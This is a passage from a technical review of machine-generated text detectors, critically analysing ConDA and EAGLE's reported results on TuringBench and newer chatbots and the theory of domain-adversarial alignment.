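The transfer from XLM to GROVER has an AUROC of 0.98 but an F1 of 44. The detector gives nearly all GROVER texts higher scores than human texts, but most of those scores fall below the threshold. With such good ranking, an F1 of 44 means the detector caught a little under 30% of the machine texts and flagged very few human ones.

A different threshold would have fixed this detector. If the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 means that a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 90% of the machine texts. The developer could have found that threshold using only human articles, which are already plentiful in the source data.

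The same problem affects much of the experiment. Excluding GPT-3 as a source, 22 of the remaining 25 transfers have an AUROC of at least 0.938, but their F1 scores range from 44 to 99. The three exceptions have FAIR_wmt19 as the target, with AUROCs between 0.766 and 0.894. Poor ranking therefore explains part of the weak adaptation to FAIR_wmt19, while the low F1 scores on GROVER are mostly due to the threshold.

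The paper compares ConDA with the source-only baseline only by F1, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain came from better ranking and how much from a threshold that happened to suit the target better. The closest evidence on ranking is the comparison with a version of ConDA without the MMD. Adding the MMD raised average AUROC by between 0.11 and 0.18 on the three targets tested, so alignment with the target does seem to improve the features and not just shift the scores.

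### Were the GPT-3 data noisy?

The supervised GPT-3 detector also ranks texts much better than it classifies them at its threshold, with an AUROC of 0.988 but an F1 of 72. ConDA achieved a higher F1 from every source generator, between 77 and 89. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that ConDA made up for noisy GPT-3 data by transferring better signals from the other generators, and they blame the same noise for GPT-3's failure as a source.

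ConDA's higher F1 than the supervised detector on GPT-3 came from a better-placed threshold. It ranked the texts slightly worse than that detector with every source generator, with AUROC scores between 0.938 and 0.982.

TuringBench's halved test texts could have misplaced the supervised detector's threshold, but the paper does not state whether the test used them.

The results of Uchendu and colleagues offer a rough check. Their RoBERTa detectors, tested on halved texts, scored 0.52 on GPT-3 and 0.58 on XLM, while the supervised detectors in the ConDA paper scored 0.72 and 0.99. Full-length test texts could explain the higher scores, but so could ConDA's limit of 256 tokens, which hides the extra length of XLM's texts but not the shortness of GPT-3's. A detector trained on GPT-3 could therefore still mistake halved human articles for machine text.

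Halved test texts would also explain why a GPT-3-trained detector seems to flag nearly everything on all five targets, since the human test articles are the same each time. But they would not explain why GPT-2 XL, whose texts are even shorter than GPT-3's, was a good source, with a mean F1 of 86. Length is probably part of the explanation, but confirming this would require a test on full-length articles. GPT-3's AUROC as a source was also poor, between 0.607 and 0.902, so a new threshold would not have fixed everything.

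### The headline figures

The abstract reports average gains of 31.7% over the best baselines and performance within 0.8% of a fully supervised detector. Both figures are for AUROC and use the best of the five sources for each target.

Averaged over the six targets, ConDA's best-source AUROC is 0.989 and the supervised detector's is 0.997, which gives the 0.8% difference. Averaged over all sources, ConDA's AUROC is 0.928, about seven points below the supervised detector's.

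The 31.7% is the relative gain of the same 0.989 over existing detectors that need no labels from the target (GLTR's four measures, DetectGPT and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector), not over the source-only baseline. The best of these detectors for each target average 0.755, which gives a gain of 30.9%. Using OpenAI's detector as the GPT-3 baseline, at 0.730, gives exactly the published 31.7%, but GLTR's entropy measure scored higher there, at 0.756. This small discrepancy looks like a slip.

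ConDA still beats these detectors without the favorable choice of source. Its average of 0.928 is 23% above 0.755, and no single existing detector averaged more than 0.62 over the six targets. But these detectors never had access to TuringBench articles, while ConDA trained on labelled ones from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. Comparing ConDA's AUROC with that of a detector trained only on the source would have been fairer.

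### Choosing a source without labels

A user without target labels can't measure which source works best. This matters most in the ChatGPT experiment, which was meant to imitate real use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treated ChatGPT's news articles as the unlabelled target and adapted a detector from each of the six older generators. The table shows each source's result on ChatGPT and its average across the five TuringBench targets.

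| Source | Mean F1, source-only | Mean F1, ConDA | Mean AUROC, ConDA | AUROC on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR_wmt19 | 64 | 89 | 0.986 | 0.877 |
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 86 | 0.970 | 0.831 |
| GROVER | 54 | 79 | 0.960 | 0.730 |
| CTRL | 57 | 84 | 0.950 | 0.653 |
| XLM | 38 | 66 | 0.942 | 0.626 |
| GPT-3 | 67 | 68 | 0.759 | 0.679 |

ConDA's AUROC on ChatGPT ranges from 0.626 to 0.877, depending on the source. DetectGPT, which needs no training, scored 0.774 on the same articles, and ConDA beat it with only two of the six sources. ConDA's average over the six is 0.733, about the same as the average of GLTR's four measures.

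Plots of the embeddings support this. Human and ChatGPT articles are close together for every source, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the detector may produce many false positives or false negatives despite its AUROC. They report no F1 score for ChatGPT.

Intuition is not a reliable way to choose the source generator. GROVER as the source gave the best AUROC on three TuringBench targets, and the paper suggests this is because GROVER's developers built it to write news. But GROVER came third when the target was ChatGPT, whose articles were also news.

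A developer with several labelled generators could instead pick the source that transfers best among them. To test this on TuringBench, one can hide each target's results and choose the source with the highest mean AUROC on the other targets. This rule picks FAIR_wmt19 for every target except FAIR_wmt19 itself, for which it picks GROVER. It improves ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.960 by the published scores, compared with 0.928 for a random source and 0.989 for the best one. It also picks FAIR_wmt19 for ChatGPT, which was the right choice. But the rule does not solve the threshold problem, as its average F1 is 79, no better than a random source, partly because GROVER scores only 27 on FAIR_wmt19.

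FAIR_wmt19 may be a good source because its articles have nearly the same number of words, and words per sentence, as the human ones, so a detector trained on them has to learn something other than length. Length can't be the whole reason, since GPT-2 XL transferred better before adaptation despite its short texts.

A developer could also train on all the labelled generators at once instead of choosing one. The paper always uses a single source. It does not test an ordinary detector trained on five generators and applied to the sixth, which would be the natural baseline for a developer who already has all six sets.

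### Tests by other groups

Huang and colleagues used ConDA in a 2024 competition at PAN, a series of shared tasks on authorship. Entrants received pairs of texts and had to pick out the human-written one. The organizers' sample data covered 1,087 news topics, each with a human article and versions by several newer models, including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Alpaca.

The team first used TuringBench's GROVER set as the labelled source and the competition data as the unlabelled target, which gave an AUROC of 0.658 and an F1 of 0.359. The human articles changed along with the generators, so the two domains no longer had human text in common when the MMD compared them. That may be one reason for the poor result, though GROVER was also a mediocre source for ChatGPT in the original paper.

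They then swapped the two sets, and the mean of the competition's five measures rose to 0.994. The scores apparently come from the team's own split of the competition data. If so, the detector had already trained on labelled text of the same kind and hardly needed adaptation. On the organizers' first test set the mean was 0.902, below the 0.965 of Binoculars, which needs no training. In the final evaluation it fell to 0.480, with an AUROC of 0.645.

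ConDA also seems to help only with the generator it adapts to. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found that it did well on its target generator but poorly on generators that were neither its source nor its target.

ConDA performed poorly in an early test on Hindi text. For *Counter Turing Test (CT2)*, Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues (2024) collected Hindi news from the BBC and the Indian broadcaster NDTV and prompted GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and two sizes of Gemma with the headlines. ConDA's accuracy ranged from 43% to 60% and its F1 from 39 to 54. J-Guard, a detector that adds journalistic features such as punctuation and number formats, was at least 98% accurate.

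The comparison is weak evidence about adaptation, because J-Guard had trained on labelled text from the same generator and news outlet as the test text. When it was trained on BBC articles and tested on NDTV ones, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 93%, depending on the generators. Kavathekar and colleagues do not state which source domain or encoder they used for ConDA. If they kept the original encoder, RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, scores near chance on Hindi would be unsurprising. ConDA is still used as a baseline for languages other than English, and *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests it on Chinese.

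## EAGLE: adversarial training that hides which generator wrote the text

ConDA learns from only one labelled generator and needs unlabelled text from the generator it must detect. EAGLE, which three of the same researchers published in 2024, trains on labelled text from several older generators and needs none from the new one. It penalizes the encoder for features that reveal which generator wrote a text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expected the remaining features to identify machine text in general, including text from generators released later. This is domain generalization with each generator as a domain, and the experiments again concern generator shift in news.

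### Domain-adversarial training

EAGLE builds on domain-adversarial training, an older machine learning method. Theory on domain adaptation suggests that a representation transfers well when no algorithm can learn to identify an input's domain from it. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) made this a training objective and reported better results than with an ordinary network. Around the same time, Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced a simple way to train almost any feed-forward network on such an objective, and tested it on images. The standard account of the method is *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016).

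The network consists of an encoder and two classifiers. The label classifier predicts what the developer cares about, here whether a text is human or machine-written. The domain classifier predicts which domain the text came from. Both classifiers train in the normal way, to reduce their own errors. The encoder changes so as to reduce the label classifier's errors but increase the domain classifier's. With step size $\eta$, encoder parameters $\theta_f$ and domain classifier parameters $\theta_d$, the updates are

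$$\theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\eta\frac{\partial L_{dom}}{\partial\theta_d},\qquad \theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{label}}{\partial\theta_f}-\omega\frac{\partial L_{dom}}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign in front of $\omega$ makes the training adversarial. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier implements it. This layer leaves the embedding unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\omega$ on the backward pass. It has no parameters, so standard software can train the whole network at once.

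RADAR and GREATER are adversarial in another sense, because their opponent is a program that alters machine-generated text to escape detection, rather than a domain classifier. RADAR uses a paraphraser, while GREATER, the method Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, searches for a few words to replace.

### One update in numbers

Suppose an embedding has only two entries, and a text from generator B has the embedding (1, 1). The label classifier gives both entries a weight of 1, so it puts the probability that the text is machine-generated at $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$. The domain classifier, which predicts whether the text came from generator A or B, uses only the first entry, with weights (2, 0), and also gives B a probability of 0.88.

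The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the embedding is the classifier's weights multiplied by the error, which is the predicted probability minus the true label. Here the error is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 for both classifiers.

| Gradient | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| From the label classifier | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| From the domain classifier | −0.24 | 0 |
| From the domain classifier, reversed ($\omega=1$) | +0.24 | 0 |
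| Label gradient plus reversed domain gradient | +0.12 | −0.12 |

Gradient descent moves each entry against its gradient, so with a step size of 1 the embedding becomes (0.88, 1.12). The first entry, which reveals the generator, has shrunk, and the second has grown. The label classifier is as confident as before because the two entries still add up to 2. Without the domain classifier, both entries would have grown to 1.12.

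The first entry helps both classifiers, so how it changes depends on $\omega$. At $\omega=0.5$ the two gradients would have cancelled and the entry would have stayed at 1. Gradient reversal can therefore remove evidence useful to a detector if it also identifies the generator.

The domain classifier learns in the same step. Its weights change from (2, 0) to (2.12, 0.12), and it again gives B a probability of 0.88 on the new embedding. The encoder's update has had no net effect yet because the classifier's update offset it. Adversarial training is harder to control than ordinary training because these updates work against each other, while in ordinary training every parameter moves to lower the same loss.

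### What EAGLE changes

The original method uses two domains, a labelled source and an unlabelled target. EAGLE uses several labelled generators, five in the main experiments, and nothing from the target. Its encoder is RoBERTa, and its domain classifier is a single linear layer that assigns each text to one of the five sources. From ConDA it keeps the synonym-replaced copies and the contrastive loss, but not the MMD. The full objective is

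$$L=\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\left(L_{CE}+\tilde{L}_{CE}\right)+\lambda_2L_{ctr}+\lambda_3L_{dom}$$

$L_{CE}$ and $\tilde{L}_{CE}$ are the human-or-machine losses on the original texts and their altered copies, $L_{ctr}$ is the contrastive loss, and $L_{dom}$ is the domain classifier's cross-entropy. $L_{dom}$ has a plus sign because the domain classifier is trained to minimize it. The reversal layer flips the sign of its gradient only for the encoder.

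If the embedding contained no information about the generator, the domain classifier could do no better than assigning each of the five sources a probability of one fifth, for a loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61. This is already true of the human articles on TuringBench, because the published sets reuse them for every generator. Each article appears with five different domain labels, so its five reversed gradients roughly cancel. The adversarial loss then acts mainly on the machine texts and moves the embeddings of the five generators' texts closer together. If each generator came with its own human texts, the domain classifier could also learn to recognize outlets and subjects, and the encoder would have to hide those too.

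Hiding the differences among five known generators doesn't ensure that a sixth will resemble them. The adversarial loss doesn't penalize the detector for relying on a trait that all five share, whether or not later models have it. The TuringBench generators, for example, all predate chatbots, and many of them repeat themselves. A detector could use repetition to identify machine text without any adversarial penalty, then miss a newer model that rarely repeats itself. ConDA, by contrast, trains on text from its target generator.

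Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose EAGLE's settings by grid search but do not say which texts they used to score them. This matters more than usual because a developer facing an unknown generator has no texts from it to tune on, though they could tune on texts from a held-out source generator. If the search used texts from the test generators, EAGLE had an advantage over the simpler detectors, which trained for three epochs at a fixed learning rate.

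### Leaving out one TuringBench generator

In the first experiment, each of the six TuringBench generators from the ConDA study serves once as the unseen target, with the other five as sources. The most important baseline is an ordinary RoBERTa detector trained on all five sources pooled, which the ConDA paper did not include. Another baseline trains five separate detectors and averages their scores. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three runs.

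| Unseen generator | Pooled sources | Average of five detectors | EAGLE | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.902 | 0.801 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| FAIR_wmt19 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.999 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| GROVER | 0.895 | 0.702 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| XLM | 0.864 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Mean | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.949 | 0.997 |

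EAGLE ranks texts better than the pooled detector on five of the six targets, and its mean is 0.044 higher. Nearly all of that gain comes from CTRL, FAIR_wmt19 and XLM. The gains on GPT-3 and GROVER are under 0.02.

Pooling alone works well. ConDA averaged 0.928 over all its transfers on the same six generators, only 0.023 more than this plain detector, which was trained without any text from the target generator. A developer who already has five labelled sets gets most of the benefit by training on all of them.

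A detector benefits from more varied source generators even when the amount of training text stays the same. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a plain BERT detector on 12,000 texts, divided equally among two to five families of generators. Going from two families to five raised its accuracy on OPT, a family it had not seen, from 72.8% to 78.1%, and on FLAN-T5 from 51.2% to 58.1%. EAGLE also generally improved when Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased its sources from three to five, but the BERT result suggests that it would have improved without adversarial training.

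On GPT-2 XL, EAGLE does clearly worse than pooling, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.995. EAGLE therefore puts twelve in 200 human-machine pairs in the wrong order, while the pooled detector gets one in 200 wrong. This may be because the sources include GPT-3, the closest relative of GPT-2 XL. The pooled detector could use traits that the two models share, while EAGLE's adversarial loss discourages these traits because they identify GPT-3. But this can't be the full explanation, because EAGLE should then also do worse when GPT-3 is the target and GPT-2 XL is a source, and there it does slightly better than pooling.

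Text length may account for some of EAGLE's gains. Length helps identify the generator in TuringBench, so gradient reversal trains the encoder to discard length information. That alone would improve transfer within the collection. The experiment doesn't equalize lengths, so it can't separate this effect from better detection of machine style.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also plot the embeddings in two dimensions. With the pooled detector, each generator's texts form their own cluster, while with EAGLE the clusters overlap more. They conclude that EAGLE has learned domain-invariant features. But a two-dimensional plot of 768-dimensional embeddings can hide differences between generators. EAGLE's domain classifier is also only a linear layer, so the embeddings may still contain information about the generator that a linear layer cannot detect. A stronger test would be to freeze the trained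 encoder and train a new, more powerful domain classifier on its embeddings.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude

The second experiment is closer to the intended use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained EAGLE and the pooled detector on text from five of the six old generators, then tested them on news text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. They repeated this for all six possible sets of five generators. The table gives the percentage of machine texts detected, with the standard deviation over the six sets in brackets. The mean for the five sets other than the best is calculated from the published mean and maximum.

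| Target | Method | Mean (SD) | Best set | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Pooled | 37 (22) | 69 | 30 |
| Claude | EAGLE | 41 (30) | 97 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | Pooled | 75 (20) | 98 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | EAGLE | 86 (15) | 99 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | Pooled | 33 (21) | 64 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | EAGLE | 58 (37) | 99 | 50 |

Detectors trained on the best source sets catch 97% to 99% of the texts, but the averages are much lower and vary widely. Any two of the six sets differ in only one of their five generators, so swapping one old model for another can determine whether the detector catches almost all of Claude's articles or misses most of them. A developer without labelled Claude text would not know which swap to make.

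On Claude, EAGLE's small advantage over pooling comes entirely from one source set. Without each method's best source set, EAGLE averages 29% and pooling 30%. The gains on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem more robust, since they are still 14 and 24 points without the best sets.

However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report these detection rates without a false-positive rate, and a detector that flagged every text would score 100 on all three targets. EAGLE may separate GPT-4 articles from human ones better than the pooled detector, or it may just give every text a higher score. The GPT-4 test set includes 2,000 human articles, so they could have reported either the false-positive rate or the AUROC, as they did for TuringBench.

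This omission could hide a high false-positive rate. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested an ordinary detector on MAGE, a large benchmark, holding out one of ten text domains at a time. The detector had a strong AUROC, but it gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from the unseen domains (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-generated. That test involved topic shift, which changes the human texts as well as the machine-generated ones. EAGLE's tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use human articles from two of TuringBench's own sources, so its false-positive rate there may be much lower. There is less reason to expect a low rate on the Claude test, which uses a borrowed data set.

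The change of measure also prevents comparing EAGLE with ConDA on newer models. Both papers use the same ChatGPT articles, but ConDA reports only an AUROC and EAGLE reports only a detection rate.

Averaging five separate detectors caught only 0.4% of Claude's texts and 1.6% of GPT-4's. On TuringBench the same approach had a mean AUROC of 0.877, so it may rank the new models' texts better than these detection rates suggest. If most of the five detectors give a new model's text a low score, a high score from one detector can't raise the average above the threshold.

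According to its abstract, EAGLE detects text from unseen generators, "including recent state-of-the-art ones such as GPT-4 and Claude", with scores within 4.7% of a fully supervised detector. The 4.7% figure appears to come from TuringBench, where the mean AUROCs of EAGLE and the supervised detector differ by 0.0477. The paper reports no supervised detector for comparison on GPT-4 and Claude.

### Each loss alone does worse than neither

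Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what each loss contributes by removing the contrastive and adversarial losses, separately and together, for three randomly chosen targets. The scores are AUROC.

| Version | CTRL | GROVER | XLM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses (EAGLE) | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Adversarial loss only | 0.763 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.859 |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.948 | 0.814 | 0.968 | 0.910 |
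| Neither | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.970 | 0.922 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that EAGLE beats every reduced version. Compared with the version that has neither loss (bottom row), the adversarial loss alone made the detector worse on all three targets, lowering its score on CTRL by 0.139. The contrastive loss alone helped on CTRL, hurt on GROVER and made almost no difference on XLM. Only the two losses together improved the detector on all three targets. Hiding the generator, the method's central idea, thus seems to help only when something else stabilizes the embedding.

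One possible explanation is that the adversarial loss lets the encoder simplify too much. The encoder could map every human article to one point and every machine article to another. The label classifier would then classify every source text correctly, and the domain classifier would have no information about which generator wrote it. The encoder could not improve on either loss, but nothing would determine where it should place an article from a new generator. The contrastive loss prevents this solution because it requires different texts to have different embeddings.

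The experiment can't confirm this, because removing the contrastive loss also removed the cross-entropy loss on the altered copies, so the version with only the adversarial loss never trained on synonym-replaced text. Perhaps the extra training texts made the encoder more stable and the contrastive loss itself did little.

The bottom row also contains a discrepancy. According to the paper, the version with neither loss is essentially the pooled detector, and their scores for CTRL and GROVER match to three decimal places. For XLM, however, this version scored 0.970 and the pooled detector scored 0.864. One of the XLM figures could be an error, since separate training runs would be unlikely to match exactly on the other two targets. It could equally be that the runs were separate and results vary greatly from run to run, even after averaging.

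Using 0.970 for XLM raises the pooled detector's mean over the six targets from 0.905 to 0.923 and reduces the main result, EAGLE's advantage, from 0.044 to 0.027. The paper doesn't report how much its TuringBench scores vary between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a difference of that size is.

### Later detectors with a domain adversary

Later work has not clearly repeated EAGLE's gain. The most prominent test of a domain-adversarial detector was a competition on the RAID benchmark, reported in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The competition ranked 23 submissions from nine teams, along with four existing detectors, by the share of machine texts they caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. The domain-adversarial entry came last at 3.2%, below the 5% expected from random scoring. A plain fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 81.3%, and the best entry caught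 99.4%.

The design of the entry probably explains this better than gradient reversal does. Agrahari, Mishra and Kumar (2025), in *Random at GenAI Detection Task 3*, describe a multilingual RoBERTa encoder with a gradient-reversed domain classifier for the eight genres in RAID and another classifier for the type of tampering, such as replacing letters with look-alikes. Besides the text, the detector received inputs encoding its genre, its generator and any tampering. The generator field in the training data has 12 values, one for each of the 11 generators and, evidently, one for human text. If the detector received that field as described, it could get the correct label from the field alone during training. The test data contained only the text and an identification number, so the detector did not have these extra inputs at test time. Agrahari and colleagues acknowledge that the detector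 does not generalize, and they did not test a version without the reversal.

The competition was also not a good place to show how domain-adversarial training helps with unseen domains, because every genre and generator in the test set also appeared in the training set. In such a setting, using domain information may work better than hiding it. *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a domain classifier that sets the weight of each of several specialized detectors.

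The two meanings of "adversarial" have also caused some confusion about what counts as a follow-up. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by Tuck and Verma as an example of adversarial training for domain-invariant features. That paper, first released as the preprint *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025), presents a method for detecting texts that someone has altered to mislead a classifier of film reviews or news topics. The method masks important words one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves, which is nearly twice as far on average for altered texts as for unaltered ones. It has no domain classifier and does not distinguish human from machine writing, so it is not evidence for or against EAGLE. Pu and colleagues cite GREATER in the same place, although its opponent also alters texts.

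Pu and colleagues' own detector, a network with separate branches for authorship and generator, does use gradient reversal in its last stage of training. Adding that stage raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.9% on unseen FLAN-T5 text and from 88.3% to 89.1% on OPT. These gains are small and can't be credited to the reversal alone, because the same stage also trains each branch further on its own task.

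## When making domains look alike helps and when it harms

ConDA's MMD and EAGLE's gradient reversal both make texts from different domains look alike to the classifier. The usual justification is a theorem that limits how much worse a classifier can do on the target domain than on the source. But the limit includes a quantity that alignment can increase and that developers can't measure without target labels.

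### The adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered every classifier $h$ in a set $H$, such as all the linear heads that fit on one fixed embedding. Apart from a correction for the limited number of texts, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The left side is the target error, the share of target texts that the detector gets wrong. On the right are three terms:

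- The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source texts that the detector gets wrong. Ordinary training lowers it.
- The divergence term $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two classifiers disagree on source texts with how often they disagree on target texts. It is the largest such difference over all pairs in $H$, and estimating it takes no labels.
- The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. It is small if one boundary separates human from machine text in both domains. Measuring it takes target labels.

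The proof compares the detector with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The detector's target error is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. This disagreement rate exceeds the one on the source by at most the divergence term. On the source, the two disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

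Training a domain classifier to tell source texts from target texts gives an estimate of the divergence. If its error rate on equal numbers of each is $e$, the divergence term is roughly $1-2e$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 1 when it is always right. Gradient reversal is meant to raise $e$, and minimizing the MMD serves a similar purpose with a different distance.

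The bound is often too loose to guarantee anything, since a domain classifier with a 10% error rate already adds 0.8 to it. A detector can also work well when the divergence is large. For example, a plain detector trained on FAIR_wmt19 had an F1 of 93 on CTRL, although the two generators write quite differently.

### A perfect match with the labels reversed

The bound holds for a fixed embedding, but alignment changes the embedding, which can change $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small numerical example in which alignment ruins a perfect classifier. The same example works with text lengths. Suppose the source texts have 100 to 300 words, spread evenly, and those over 200 words are machine-written. The target texts have 500 to 700 words, and those under 600 are machine-written. A detector that flags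 every text between 200 and 600 words makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda$ is 0.

Now suppose the encoder subtracts 400 from the length of every target text. The two domains match exactly and the divergence is 0. But the machine texts are the longer ones in the source and the shorter ones in the target. Any decision the detector makes about a given length is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. If training brings the source error to 0, the detector gets every target text wrong. The source error and the divergence, which the developer can measure, are then both 0, but $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

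This complete reversal cannot happen on TuringBench, because its domains share the same human articles. If two domains match exactly, their machine texts must match too. This may help explain why the MMD improved ConDA's ranking so much.

### Different shares of machine text

Alignment can also fail because the two domains contain different shares of machine text. Suppose machines wrote half of 1,000 source texts but only a tenth of 1,000 target texts, and the two sets of embeddings match exactly. The detector works only from the embeddings, so it must flag the same share of texts in both domains.

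| Share flagged in both domains | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Training on source labels pushes the detector towards the case in the top row, where it flags 500 target texts. At most 100 of those are machine-written, so it wrongly flags at least 400 of the 900 human-written texts.

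Raising the threshold would probably not fix this detector. Even if all 100 target machine texts are among the 500 it flags, the other 400 are human texts in the same part of the embedding space, and the detector can't learn to tell the two apart from the source labels. If it ranks those 500 texts in random order, its AUROC is 0.78.

In general, the two errors add up to at least the difference between the class shares. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for classifiers that must flag two groups of people at the same rate, and the argument is the same for domains. Zhao and colleagues' earlier bound also covers partial alignment:

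$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

$Y$ stands for the labels, $Z$ for the embeddings, and $d_{JS}$ for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the distance between the two domains' label distributions is at least as large as the distance between their embedding distributions. In the example above, the guaranteed minimum total error is only about 0.07, but it rises as the embeddings of the two domains move closer together.

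Zhao and colleagues observed a matching pattern when they trained domain-adversarial networks on three digit-image datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

The ConDA and EAGLE experiments could not reveal this problem, because TuringBench has roughly as many articles from each generator as from people. On a real platform, the developer doesn't know the share of machine text, which may be far from half. The problem can affect ConDA, because it aligns the source with unlabelled target text, but not EAGLE, which aligns only labelled sources that the developer can balance.

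### Aligning each class separately

The obvious remedy is to match human texts with human texts and machine texts with machine texts across the two domains. A different mix of human and machine texts in each domain then does no harm. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that after such a match, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the detector's error on its worse class in the source.

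This is difficult because the target texts have no labels. One method gives the domain classifier both the embedding and the detector's predictions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that the lower bound still applies, because matching the predictions across domains again makes the detector flag the same share of texts in each.

Their solution is to reweight the source before aligning it. In the example, each machine text in the source would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each human text 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so that the weighted source is also one-tenth machine-written. The weights depend on the target's share of machine text, which they estimate by taking the share of target texts the detector flags and correcting it for the detector's error rates on the source. This correction assumes that the error rates are the same on the target, which may not hold under domain shift.

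Reweighting helped a good deal on images. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the source images in half of the classes. Ordinary training reached 51.3% accuracy on the target, domain-adversarial training 51.8%, and the reweighted version of domain-adversarial training 57.6%. Using the true class shares instead of estimates raised the last figure to 60.9%. But these are the best target accuracies at any point in training, and a developer without target labels could not know when to stop.

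Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *RLSbench*, choosing settings and stopping points using only source data. They compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 source-target pairs covering images, text and tables. The methods often beat the source-only baseline when class proportions were similar in the source and target, but all except one fell below it when the proportions differed severely. Reweighted adversarial training also often fell below it.

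A simpler correction worked better. It balances the classes in each round of training, using the model's predictions as labels for the target data, and then rescales the final scores by the estimated class shares. This often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class shares changed a lot and made little difference otherwise. On text, however, the best method overall was an ordinary classifier trained on the source data, with its scores rescaled. With two classes, rescaling only moves the threshold, so it cannot improve AUROC.

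Aligning domains both overall and class by class can remove the information a detector needs. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on fairness, shows that when class shares differ between domains, embeddings that match in both ways contain no information about the class. Each domain mixes human and machine texts in different proportions, so if each class has the same distribution of embeddings in both domains, the overall distributions can match only if the human and machine distributions are identical.

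### Ordinary training on images

Even with equal class shares, alignment has to beat pooling all the labelled sources and training normally. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the two approaches on seven image datasets, always testing on a domain absent from training. They gave every method the same network, the same image augmentations and 20 random choices of hyperparameters, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of ordinary training and four alignment methods, grouped by which images were used to choose the hyperparameters.

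| Method | Settings chosen on source images | Settings chosen on target images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Domain-adversarial, class by class | 66.1 | 68.7 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point. Using target images to choose the settings added about two points to every method in the table, which is more than any difference between the methods. A carefully tuned method can therefore look better than an untuned baseline even if its central idea contributes nothing. EAGLE was compared with less carefully tuned detectors, so its advantage could come from tuning.

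Later results are mixed, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that ordinary training can't be beaten. On DomainNet, another image collection, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists 44.0% for ordinary training, 38.3% for domain-adversarial training and 23.4% for MMD. On PACS, which contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5%, 83.7% and 84.6% for the same three methods, though it takes these figures from earlier papers.

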